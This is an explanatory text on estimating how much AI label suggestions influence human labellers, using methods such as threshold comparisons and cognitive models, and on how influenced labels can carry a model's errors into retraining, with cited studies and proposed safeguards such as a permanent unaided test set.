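Many projects have already collected their labels by the time anyone asks about influence. They have a log of what the model suggested, what the labeller submitted and perhaps how long each label took, but they didn't hide any suggestions, lock first answers or plant errors. Such a log can provide some evidence of influence, but only with assumptions that would be unnecessary if suggestions had been hidden at random.

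### Why a simple regression fails

A regression can estimate how much more often people choose "book review" when the model suggests it, but this difference doesn't isolate the model's influence, because the model computes its suggestion from the same page that the labeller reads. A page that discusses a novel's plot and gives the novel four stars will lead both of them to "book review", even if the labeller never looks at the suggestion.

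Suppose half of the pages in the running example are book reviews, and mistakes are equally common in both directions.

| Labellers | Choose "book review" when the model suggests it | Choose "book review" when it suggests the other label | Difference | True effect of changing the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every suggestion | 64% | 36% | 28 points | 0 points |
| Adopt half of the suggestions | 82% | 18% | 64 points | 50 points |

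The regression estimates a large effect for labellers who ignore the model completely and overstates the effect for those who adopt half of its suggestions.

Controlling for features of the page, such as its length and vocabulary, doesn't solve the problem. If the analyst leaves out a feature that affects both the model's suggestion and the labeller's own judgement, the suggestion's estimated effect will also reflect that feature. If the analyst includes every feature the model uses, pages with identical features will have identical suggestions, so the analyst can't compare matching pages that received different suggestions.

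*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves a general version of this result for predictions that change the outcomes they forecast. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. If the prediction is a fixed function of the recorded features, the data cannot determine its effect without further assumptions, because a rule that ignores the prediction and uses only the features can fit every record as well as the true rule does. In labelling, a log could be equally consistent with people following the model and with people reading the page and reaching the model's answer themselves, however many labels it contained.

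They also simulated the problem with 200,000 examples based on US census data. The outcome depended on people's features and, with a strength of α, on the prediction. A regression that included both estimated the prediction's effect as 1 + α and found no direct effect of the features, so a true effect of 0.5 would be estimated as 1.5.

### Three ways to recover the effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three conditions that can make the effect recoverable. All of them require a record of the predictions people received.

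One way to estimate influence is to use randomness in the model's predictions. Some labelling projects may have this by accident, because language models often choose their output partly at random and can suggest different labels for the same page. An analyst could run the model many times on each page to estimate how likely each suggestion was, then compare the labels people chose on pages that had the same probability of a "book review" suggestion but received different suggestions. The settings for these runs must match those in the original project. The comparison also fails if labellers could request new suggestions until they got one they liked, since the final suggestion would then partly reflect their own judgement.

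The prediction's effect can also be recovered if the prediction depends on the features in a more complicated way than people's direct response does. Suppose the prediction is x² + x for some feature x, and the outcome is 2x plus half the prediction, which gives 2.5x + 0.5x². If we assume the direct effect of x is linear, the x² term can only have come from the prediction, so its coefficient, 0.5, is the prediction's effect. This assumption is hard to defend in labelling, because people's own reading of a page may be just as complicated as the model's.

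The remaining condition is that predictions come in separate categories, so a small change in the item can suddenly change the prediction people see. The threshold method relies on these sudden changes.

### The threshold method

Many tools flag an item only when the model's confidence reaches a cut-off. Pages scoring 0.59 and 0.61 should be almost the same, but with a cut-off of 0.6, only the second gets a flag. If labellers choose "book review" much more often just above the cut-off than just below it, the flag is probably responsible. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

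The analyst first collects the model's original confidence score for every page, including pages without flags, and checks that the cut-off stayed the same. The analyst then calculates the share of pages labelled "book review" at each confidence score and fits a line on either side of the cut-off. The gap between the two lines at the cut-off of 0.6 estimates the flag's effect.

The lines are needed because people would label more pages "book review" as the score rises even without flags. Suppose they choose that label on 45% of pages scoring just under 0.6 and 61% of pages scoring just over. If the share normally rises by 4 points between neighbouring bands, the flag accounts for about 12 of the 16 points.

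Fogliato and colleagues applied this method to their veterinary radiologists, whose AI system flagged findings when its confidence was 0.6 or more. They regressed the radiologists' reports on the AI's confidence and on whether the AI flagged the finding.

| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported findings with confidence of 0.55 to 0.59 | 20% | 25% |
| Reported findings with confidence of 0.60 to 0.65 | 48% | 40% |
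| Estimated jump at 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The jumps mean that a flag raised the probability of reporting a finding by an estimated 24 percentage points when the AI's output was visible from the start and by 11 points when it appeared after a first answer. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 6 points.

These figures measure only the effect of the flag, because the radiologists could see the AI's confidence score on both sides of the cut-off. A score of 0.59 may also have influenced them, but it would not have contributed to the jump.

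The jump of 0.11 also raises a question about the method. The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's flags revised very few answers, and only 47 revisions added a finding that the AI had flagged. The AI flagged about 11% of the possible findings, or roughly 1,160 across these radiologists, so the revisions raised reporting of flagged findings by only about 4 percentage points on average. Unless the revisions clustered just above the cut-off, much of the jump must have been in their first answers.

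The findings just above 0.6 may therefore have been easier to see than those just below, or a straight line may have fitted the data poorly. Either problem would probably have inflated the other group's jump too, since both groups read the same 40 images. The difference between the groups, 13 points with a margin of about 8, is better evidence that flags had more influence when they appeared immediately. Running the same analysis on the first answers alone would have been a useful check, because the radiologists had not yet seen the flags, so the flags could not have caused any jump there.

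#### What the method assumes

The main assumption is that people's unaided labels would change smoothly across the cut-off. This fails if something else changes at the same score. For instance, a tool might send pages above 0.6 to more experienced labellers or move them to the top of the queue. It could also fail if someone chose the cut-off after looking at the labels.

The method needs many items close to the cut-off. With 100 pages on each side, the 16-point raw difference in the earlier example has a margin of error of about 14 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 750 pages on each side, and estimating the slopes of the lines adds uncertainty. Widening the bands brings in more pages but makes the two sides less alike.

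Suppose a tool always shows one of two labels, and its suggestion changes from "not a book review" to "book review" at a score of 0.5. The jump there is the adoption rate, r, for pages near that score. Labellers who adopt half of the suggestions would produce a jump of 50 percentage points. If the tool shows either a flag or nothing, the jump instead measures the effect of adding a suggestion.

In both cases, the result holds only near the cut-off. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that it can extend to other items if the effects of the item and the prediction add together, but they are unlikely to do so in labelling. If 95% of people would call a page a book review unaided, a flag can raise that share by at most 5 points, so an effect of 24 points at 0.6 can't apply to every page. Pages near a cut-off are also often hard for the model to classify, and labellers may be unusually open to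 suggestions on them.

Some systems base their suggestions on several scores or rules instead of one cut-off. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) extends the method to these systems by calculating, for each case, the average probability of a recommendation among cases with similar inputs. If those similar cases all receive the same recommendation, the probability is 0 or 1 and the case provides no comparison. If they receive different recommendations, the analyst can compare cases with the same average probability. The recorded inputs must include everything the algorithm used, which is easier to arrange for a bail formula than for a model that reads whole web pages.

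### Inferring the answer people would have given

When there is no useful cut-off, researchers can instead predict each person's unaided answer and compare it with the answer they gave after seeing the suggestion. One cognitive model uses this approach to estimate reliance on an AI in image labelling. It doesn't require people to answer every item before seeing the suggestion, but they must label some items unaided.

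For unaided items, the inputs are the person's label, their stated confidence (low, medium or high) and the correct label. For assisted items, they are the final label, the correct label, the AI's suggestion and the AI's confidence. The model uses the unaided items to estimate θ, the probability that a particular person would label a particular item correctly without help:

log[θ / (1 − θ)] = s × a − d

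Here a is the person's ability, d is the item's difficulty, and s is how strongly the item separates able people from less able ones. The model then assumes that people keep their own answer if it matches the suggestion and otherwise switch to the suggestion with probability α. If the suggestion is right, the probability of a correct final label is:

θ + (1 − θ)α

This is the formula for agreement on right suggestions in the running example, with θ in place of h and α in place of r. Unlike h and r, θ can vary by person and item, and α can vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which AI they are using. People's unaided confidence is unknown on assisted items, so the model infers it from θ, allowing for people sometimes being confident and wrong.

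Adjusting for difficulty can change the conclusion considerably. Suppose people match correct suggestions on 85% of the pages in each of two groups. If they would have been right unaided on 70% of the first group and 50% of the second, α is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5, for the first group and 0.35/0.50, or 0.7, for the second.

The model's developers tested it with 60 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "dog" and "bicycle". Each person labelled 64 images unaided and 192 with an AI's suggestions, in alternating blocks. Another 75 people gave a first answer to every image and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The switching rates the model inferred for the first group followed the same pattern as those observed in the second group. People followed the AI more when they were unsure, when it was confident and when it was more accurate overall. The model could also predict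 answers the developers had not used to fit it.

This is stronger evidence for the pattern than for the exact adoption rates, which differed somewhat between the groups. Answering first can make people less willing to switch, as it apparently did with the veterinary radiologists, so the second group's rates are an imperfect standard. Everyone also learned the correct answer after each image, which labellers rarely do in practice.

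Other research also suggests that adoption depends on confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of the cases where they had been least confident and 35.9% of those where they had been most confident, a difference that a single adoption rate would hide.

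A model can still mislead if its assumptions about mistakes are wrong. The image model assumes that people who make a mistake unaided are equally likely to choose any of the wrong labels, but people and AI systems may both mistake a blurred cat for a dog. Suppose people are right on 40% of difficult images unaided and, with no influence, choose the AI's wrong label on 20%. The model would predict only 4%, so it would estimate an adoption rate of about 17%. With two labels, only one mistake is possible, so this problem disappears if the estimate of difficulty is accurate.

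The adoption rate in this model also doesn't depend directly on whether the suggestion is right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses separate rates for switching after right and wrong advice:

Accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − FAR) + (1 − h)m × HR

These rates correspond to the answer-first measures. The hit rate (HR) is relative AI reliance, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is 1 minus relative self-reliance. Final accuracy alone cannot determine both rates, since many combinations of the two would produce the same accuracy.

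The image model needs unaided labels, which limits its use with ordinary logs. In the experiment, a typical image had unaided labels from 15 people, whereas many projects have only one label per item. A project with no unaided labels would have to collect some. If it did so by hiding suggestions at random, comparing labels made with and without suggestions would already give the average influence, and the model would be useful mainly for estimating how influence varies between people and situations.

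### Allowing for different types of user

An average adoption rate can also combine people who behave very differently. In the crowd project, labellers would on average agree with 82% of suggestions and be 77.5% accurate whether everyone adopted half of the suggestions, or half of the labellers adopted all of them and the other half ignored the model. In the second case, however, half of the labellers would still judge independently.

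In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) estimated influence separately for each person. They recruited crowd workers to predict from short profiles whether patients had diabetes, and analysed the answers of 202 who passed an attention check. They used the answers of the 53 who worked without AI help to model how people weigh facts such as age and blood glucose. They then estimated how far AI help shifted those weights for the people who received it.

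When the AI's recommendation appeared immediately, their method predicted 80% of final decisions, compared with 77% for the best standard method they tested. They found that people who did well on a short test of reflective thinking were more influenced than intuitive thinkers. They suggest that reflective people may have noticed that the AI, which was 87% accurate, was usually right.

Differences in unaided accuracy could also explain this result. The researchers didn't have unaided answers from the people who saw recommendations at once, so they used the unaided group's average judgments as the baseline for everyone. If reflective people are more accurate unaided, they will agree more often with an accurate AI even when it has no influence on them. In the running example, a labeller who ignores every suggestion and is right on 80% of pages would match the model on 71%. An analyst who assumed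 the usual 70% accuracy would expect a match on 64% and wrongly estimate that labeller's adoption rate at 0.19.

In *Mix and Match*, Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues (2024) tried to infer both people's unaided judgement and their use of AI from assisted decisions alone. Their method treats decisions as a mixture of several types, which differ in how heavily people weigh the consequences of a mistake and how strongly they respond to differences in expected benefit. The same person can behave like different types on different cases. The researchers compared versions with two to six types, using a statistical criterion that rewards a good fit but penalises complexity.

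| Task | Estimated share of each type |
|---|---|
| Predicting diabetes | 26% and 74% |
| Predicting income | 13% and 87% |
| Assessing loan risk | 29%, 38% and 33% |

In the diabetes and income tasks, the larger group worried more about mistakes and needed more confidence before accepting a recommendation. This grouping is a useful description of the data, but it may not correspond to real groups of people, since a different decision formula could divide people differently.

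Lu and colleagues checked the inferred unaided judgements against pilot data from people who did the diabetes and loan tasks without AI. Their method predicted these answers about as well as a model trained on other unaided answers, and better when that model had little training data. This is encouraging, but the comparison model may not have been very good. In Li and colleagues' experiment, which supplied the diabetes data, a model trained on unaided answers predicted only 67% of such answers correctly.

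The result that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved also applies to this method. Without random variation in the recommendations, it can separate people's judgement from the AI's influence only by assuming a particular form for each. A project could use the method to look for differences between labellers, but should test the most important differences by hiding some suggestions.

### Response times, streaks and self-reports

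Most labelling tools record how long people spend on each item, but flagging quick answers as possibly unchecked would have done little to find the mistakes in Beck and colleagues' carbon dioxide experiment. Participants averaged 55 seconds per item whether their answer was right or wrong, and they spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds).

The evidence on people's overall speed is less clear. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, but in a regression that adjusted for attitudes to AI, demographics and experimental condition, people who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest, so response times may fall just because people have learned the task.

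Response time is more useful for ruling out careful work than for showing independence. A labeller who accepts the model's label for a 2,000-word page after one second can't have read the page, though they might have recognised a book review from its title. A long pause is weaker evidence of independence, because an anchored labeller may spend it looking for reasons to agree with the model.

Long streaks of acceptances have a similar limitation. Beck and colleagues suggest that projects could monitor people who accept or reject every suggestion. This would identify someone who always clicks "accept", but shorter streaks are common even among careful people. Both the specialists who never adopt suggestions and the crowd workers who adopt half of them agree with the model on 82% of pages. If agreement on each page were independent of agreement on the others, a labeller in either project would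 have about three streaks of at least 20 acceptances per 1,000 pages.

Researchers have also looked for a rising acceptance rate as a sign of influence. In the German study, Beck and colleagues concluded from stable acceptance rates that the students had remained critical of the suggestions. The students did make many corrections, including changing 101 "support" suggestions to neutral or unrelated. But the rates would also be stable if the suggestions had influenced the students from the first tweet, and a rising rate could simply mean that the model was improving.

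Asking people whether a model influenced them is easy, but to answer accurately they would have to know what they would have chosen without its suggestion. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) asks participants to rate from 1 to 5 how much the AI influenced their decisions. It separately records "adherence", defined as giving the same final answer as the AI. Neither measure establishes what a participant would have chosen alone, and someone could follow the AI without realising it.

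Self-reports can still help explain results from a stronger method. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists said the AI had been useful on 36% of images when they saw its output from the start, compared with 17% when they had answered first. This fits the larger jump in the first group, although the difference in ratings could have been due to chance. Some radiologists said the AI had helped them notice minor findings, which may explain why its flags had the most effect on findings that did not need urgent care. But a radiologist might find a flag useful without being influenced by it, because it confirmed what they had already seen, and several said the AI had reinforced their confidence.

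## What happens when influenced labels train the next model

When a project trains its next model on assisted labels, the current model's mistakes can end up in the training data. Labellers correct some of them. Whether they correct a particular mistake depends on how often they adopt suggestions and how accurate they would be unaided.

### When an error survives retraining

Suppose the model in the running example gets every magazine review wrong. The share of these pages that end up with a wrong label is the rate at which labellers agree with wrong suggestions:

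Share of wrong labels = r + (1 − r)(1 − h)

With an unaided accuracy (h) of 0.70 and an adoption rate (r) of 0.5, 65% of the labels are wrong. A new model that learns the most common label for magazine reviews will repeat the error, and labellers will see the same wrong suggestion in the next round. If they had worked unaided, only 30% of the labels would have been wrong, and the new model would have corrected the error.

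The error persists when more than half of the labels are wrong, which happens when r is above 1 − 1/(2h). For labellers who are right on 70% of pages unaided, this threshold is 0.286.

| Unaided accuracy on these pages (h) | Adoption rate above which the error survives |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.167 |
| 70% | 0.286 |
| 80% | 0.375 |
| 95.7% | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.5 |

Even labellers who would never make a mistake unaided preserve the error if they adopt more than half of the model's suggestions. If they would mislabel more than half of the magazine reviews unaided, the error persists even when the model doesn't influence them.

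Adopting half of the suggestions still makes the crowd project's labels more accurate overall, so suggestions can improve a project's labels while leaving it unable to correct the model's consistent mistakes.

For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the new model trains only on the latest labels, can recognise magazine reviews as a group, and learns whichever label is more common in that group. It also assumes that labellers are equally likely to adopt any suggestion, and that the group is large enough for chance not to matter. With only 15 unaided labels, there would be about a 5% chance that most of them were wrong.

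#### Models that copy the mixture

Some models reproduce the proportions of labels in their training data instead of learning the majority label, so if 65% of magazine reviews carry the wrong label, the next model gets about 65% of them wrong. The table shows the share of magazine reviews that successive models get wrong.

| Model version | Learns the majority label, r = 0.2 | Learns the majority label, r = 0.5 | Copies the proportions, r = 0.5 |
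|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Third | 0% | 100% | 47.5% |
| Fourth | 0% | 100% | 39% |
| Eventually | 0% | 100% | 30% |

Copying the proportions gradually reduces the error on magazine reviews, but it also spreads the labellers' random mistakes to pages the first model got right. Overall accuracy falls from 85% to 77.5%, then to 74%, and eventually to the 70% that people achieve unaided.

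Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied both kinds of model over many rounds of retraining. In each round they added new human labels and labels taken directly from the latest model, which is equivalent to people adopting a fixed share of suggestions. They proved that if training never shifts a model's bias more than δ from its data's bias, the total shift stays below δ/(1 − r), where r is the model's share of the new labels. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%.

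Their experiments show how much δ matters. In one, half of the images were of dogs, and the classifier behaved much like a model that copies proportions. The share of images it labelled as dogs rose by only 0.3 percentage points when it supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Accuracy improved over the same period because the training set was growing.

In the other experiment, a model labelled people in photographs of activities such as cooking. In the tracked categories, 70% of the human labels were "female", but the first model gave that label 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the model's rate was 95% when half of the new labels came from the model and 97% when 80% of them did. Most of the increase therefore came from the first round of training, before any feedback. The human labels in these experiments never changed in response to the model, which may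 be too optimistic an assumption for a labelling project.

### Why the new model's score can mislead

Projects often test a new model on recent labels that they kept out of training. If labellers saw the old model's suggestions, those test labels favour any new model that makes the same mistakes.

Suppose a team must choose between its old model, which is right on 85% of pages, and a new one that is right on every page. The team's labellers adopt half of the old model's suggestions.

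| Labels used for the test | Old model's score | Perfect model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 82% | 77.5% |
| Unaided | 64% | 70% |

The perfect model scores lower than the other model on the assisted labels. The unaided labels contain more mistakes, and both models score low on them, but the perfect model correctly ranks first.

The model's score on assisted labels can also rise without the model improving. If labellers began adopting 80% of suggestions instead of 50%, the old model's score would rise from 82% to 93%. GPT-4's F1 score rose for the same reason in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where only the labels had changed.

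*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes this problem for a company that keeps retraining its model on decisions its employees make with the model's help. Each new model will be better than the last if employees improve on the model's suggestions, and worse if they make the suggestions worse. In both cases the process can settle at a stable point where the model and the people using it perform equally well. A company that scores its models only against those decisions can't tell whether they are improving or getting worse.

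They also had 1,408 people each solve ten knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. People saw suggestions from models of different quality and improved on many of them, though they sometimes submitted a solution worse than the suggested one. Bonuses for good performance made no clear difference. From these results, the researchers estimated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the maximum value.

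That estimate is encouraging, but it is based on a single round of decisions and on the assumption that each new model would learn people's solutions perfectly. Knapsack problems are also unusually easy to check, because anyone can add up the value of each of two solutions and keep the better one. Labellers have no similar calculation for checking whether "book review" is the right label.

### When the model chooses what people see

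The calculations so far assume that people label some magazine reviews. With active learning, the model's errors can also affect which pages they label. Many systems pick the pages on which the model is least confident, so people may never see a page that it mislabels with high confidence.

Suppose the model makes half of its mistakes with high confidence, and these affect 7.5% of all pages. If people see only low-confidence pages, these mistakes stay in the labels even when r is 0. A test set drawn from the same queue would exclude them too. Similarly, if people check only the pages the model has marked as book reviews, they can remove the wrongly marked pages but can't find the book reviews the model missed.

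*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Ensign and colleagues about an extreme form of this in policing. If a city sends officers to areas only in proportion to the crime they discover there, it will eventually send all of them to the area that started with a slightly higher crime rate. The city collects little evidence about the other areas, so it has no way to correct the imbalance. A labelling system that looks for book reviews only on websites where it has already found them could narrow its search similarly.

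Adding random pages to the queue helps, but is not enough alone. In a batch of 1,000 pages that includes 100 random ones, the model would be confidently wrong on seven or eight of the random pages. Labellers who adopt half of the suggestions would still give 65% of these the wrong label. The system therefore also needs to hide its suggestions on the random pages.

### An experiment on both halves of the loop

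In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested how people's biases affect a model and how the model then affects people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose that answer 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. When they tested it on 300 new groups, again with an equal split, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

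The network probably amplified the bias because the labels were noisy, with only 63% of them correct. When the researchers trained it on correct labels and switched just enough of them to make 53% "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Because the faces didn't predict the random labels, it did best by always choosing the more common one, like the model that learns the majority label for magazine reviews.

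Another 50 people then worked with the biased network. They first judged 150 groups of faces alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of another 300 groups, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also shifted towards its bias, from 51% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61% in the last, so they had picked up the bias from earlier trials.

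#### Human partners and accurate algorithms

For comparison, the researchers replaced the network with people who had studied the original participants' answers. These people chose "more sad" 55% of the time, so they amplified the bias little, if at all. Participants who saw these people's answers changed their own in only 11% of disagreements, and their first answers showed no clear drift.

Two further groups show that people responded both to the answers and to where they thought the answers came from.

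| Actual source of the answers | What participants were told | Answers changed after disagreement | "More sad" first answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 61% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 55% |

In a separate experiment, working with an accurate algorithm improved people's judgement. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Their average error was 15.0 percentage points when they worked alone and 13.5 when they worked with an algorithm that was always right. They gave their estimates before seeing its answer, so they couldn't have been copying. When they worked with an algorithm that overstated the percentage by about 25 points, their own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. They believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the measured influence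 of the two was about equal.

#### What this means for labelling

Glickman and Sharot's results support each step of the loop. Slightly biased labels produced a more biased model, and that model made people's own judgements more biased. But they did not train a second network on the later judgements, so they did not test whether the bias would keep growing. Participants also saw each group of faces only once, for half a second, whereas someone labelling a web page can reread it, which may protect them from the model's influence.

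The drift in first answers is a problem for the survival calculation because h may not stay fixed. If labellers' unaided accuracy on magazine reviews fell from 70% to 60% as they got used to the model's labels, the switch would come at an adoption rate of 0.167 instead of 0.286. Labellers who adopt 20% of suggestions would then correct the error at first but later preserve it.

### Film ratings and species identification

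Researchers noticed the risk to training data in recommender systems long before language models. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) studied MovieLens, a website that predicts how much its users will like a film. When people rated films again with a prediction on the screen, their ratings moved towards it. Cosley and colleagues warned that these influenced ratings may be less useful for recommending films to other people.

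According to University of Michigan lecture notes on the study, people gave a film the same rating again about 60% of the time, and more often when they saw an accurate prediction. Testing a site's predictions on those ratings would make them look more accurate than they were. The researchers also altered some predictions. One of them, Konstan, says in innovations-report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a system that misleads people gains some influence in the short term but loses their trust in the long term. That loss of trust might limit a feedback loop, but only if people notice the errors.

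A current example is iNaturalist, a website where people post photographs of wild plants and animals and help one another identify them. Its computer vision model suggests species, and iNaturalist trains the model on photographs and identifications from the site. Observations can become "Research Grade" when users agree on the identification. iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy* (2024) explains that the team tests each monthly model on Research Grade observations that were not in its training data, and counts the model's answer as correct if it matches the community's identification. However, some of those identifications may have started as suggestions from an earlier model.

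iNaturalist has also checked the community's identifications. In a discussion on the site's mailing list, *obs jakob and wouter have ID'd*, Loarie (2017) proposed asking experts to identify observations with a "blind" tool that hid the community's opinions. According to iNaturalist's *Identification quality experiment update*, the experts judged 92% of the sampled observations correct. Four later experiments covered 22,000 observations, including 12,464 Research Grade ones. iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024) puts the accuracy of Research Grade observations at 95%.

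These results are good evidence that the loop has not made the site's labels unreliable overall, but weaker evidence that the model has no influence on them. In the later experiments, iNaturalist asked people to add identifications to live observations, some of which were already Research Grade, so people could probably see earlier answers. An average of 95% could also hide a few species that the model and the community consistently get wrong. One user commented on the 2024 post that the model often suggests the orchid *Spathoglottis plicata* for quite different orchids, and wondered whether the model's training data already contained misidentified plants. To test for a loop, the site could check how often wrong identifications match the suggestion the user saw.

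The 95% figure also doesn't measure the model's accuracy. *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, a forum discussion, points out that the two can't be compared because the team scores the model against the community and the community against experts.

### Safeguards

#### A permanent unaided test set

The most useful safeguard is a random sample of pages that people label without suggestions and that no model ever trains on. The project tests every new model on these same labels, which no earlier model has influenced. Labels held back from a seeding phase can start this sample. The project should add new random pages as its material changes, preferably labelled by people who have not worked with the model, since its influence can carry over to unaided answers.

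The set may need to be large. With one unaided label on each of 500 pages, the perfect model's 6-point lead over the old one would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points. A model that fixed only a third of the old one's mistakes would lead by 2 points, and measuring that lead to within 1 point would take about 1,900 pages.

An overall score can also miss errors that build up as a model is retrained. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated repeated retraining of models that predicted deaths in intensive care. When a model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation changed the patient's label to match, with a probability that works like r. When this probability was 1, false alarms kept increasing with each update, and lower probabilities slowed the increase. But in one test, AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients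 by risk, stayed almost the same even on clean test data, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order while predicting death for too many of them. A labelling project should therefore track false positives and false negatives separately, as well as an overall score.

#### A record of each suggestion

For every label, the project should record what the model suggested, which version suggested it and whether the labeller saw it. With two possible labels and a known adoption rate, this is enough to estimate what people would have chosen unaided:

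Unaided disagreement = share of suggestions changed / (1 − r)

In the crowd project, labellers change the suggestion on 35% of magazine reviews. Dividing by 0.5 gives an unaided disagreement rate of 70%, so most labellers would have chosen a different label from the model's if they had worked alone. The project can look for other groups of pages where labellers change more than 25% of suggestions, and have people relabel those pages without suggestions. This is only a rough screen, because people may adopt suggestions more often on some kinds of page than on others.

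#### More weight on unaided labels

If the project stores unaided labels separately, it can weight them more heavily in training. With r at 0.5, at least 43% of the labels on magazine reviews would have to be unaided for most labels to be right. If only a fifth were unaided, each would have to count more than three times as much as an assisted label for the right label to have the most weight.

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* proposes a related method that weights each label by the probability that the user made a mistake. Using one average probability for the whole crowd project could make things worse. Only 29% of changed labels are right across the project, so the method would give them little weight, even on magazine reviews, where every changed label is right. The project would need separate error rates for different kinds of page, and unaided labels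 to estimate them.

#### Tests of these methods

The evidence for these safeguards comes mostly from simulations. Adam and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of retraining on labels that a model had corrupted. Keeping all the original clean data helped, and frequent updates then did no more harm than occasional ones. When they discarded older data, frequent updates made the model deteriorate faster.

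The best method on the intensive-care data was to drop every new case the model had predicted as positive, since only those labels could be wrong. In labelling, a suggestion can cause a mistake in either direction, so the equivalent would be to train only on unaided labels. The next best method gave more weight to examples that improved the model's performance on a small set of clean labels, but it did worse than ordinary training when no labels were corrupted.

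Adam and colleagues also tried to find the corrupted labels afterwards. None of the three methods they tested did better than chance on credit risk data, which is a strong reason to record suggestions during labelling. They recommend an answer-first design for a random fraction of patients.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) bases its simulation on CHARTwatch, which warns staff at a Toronto hospital when a patient may be about to deteriorate. If staff act on a correct warning and the patient recovers, the record looks like a false alarm, so retraining on it can make the model miss real danger. Using surveys and patient records from 100 consecutive alerts, the researchers estimated that each retraining would reduce AUC by less than 2 percentage points, but that the losses would add up. In the simulations, removing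 from the retraining data patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate reduced the problem.
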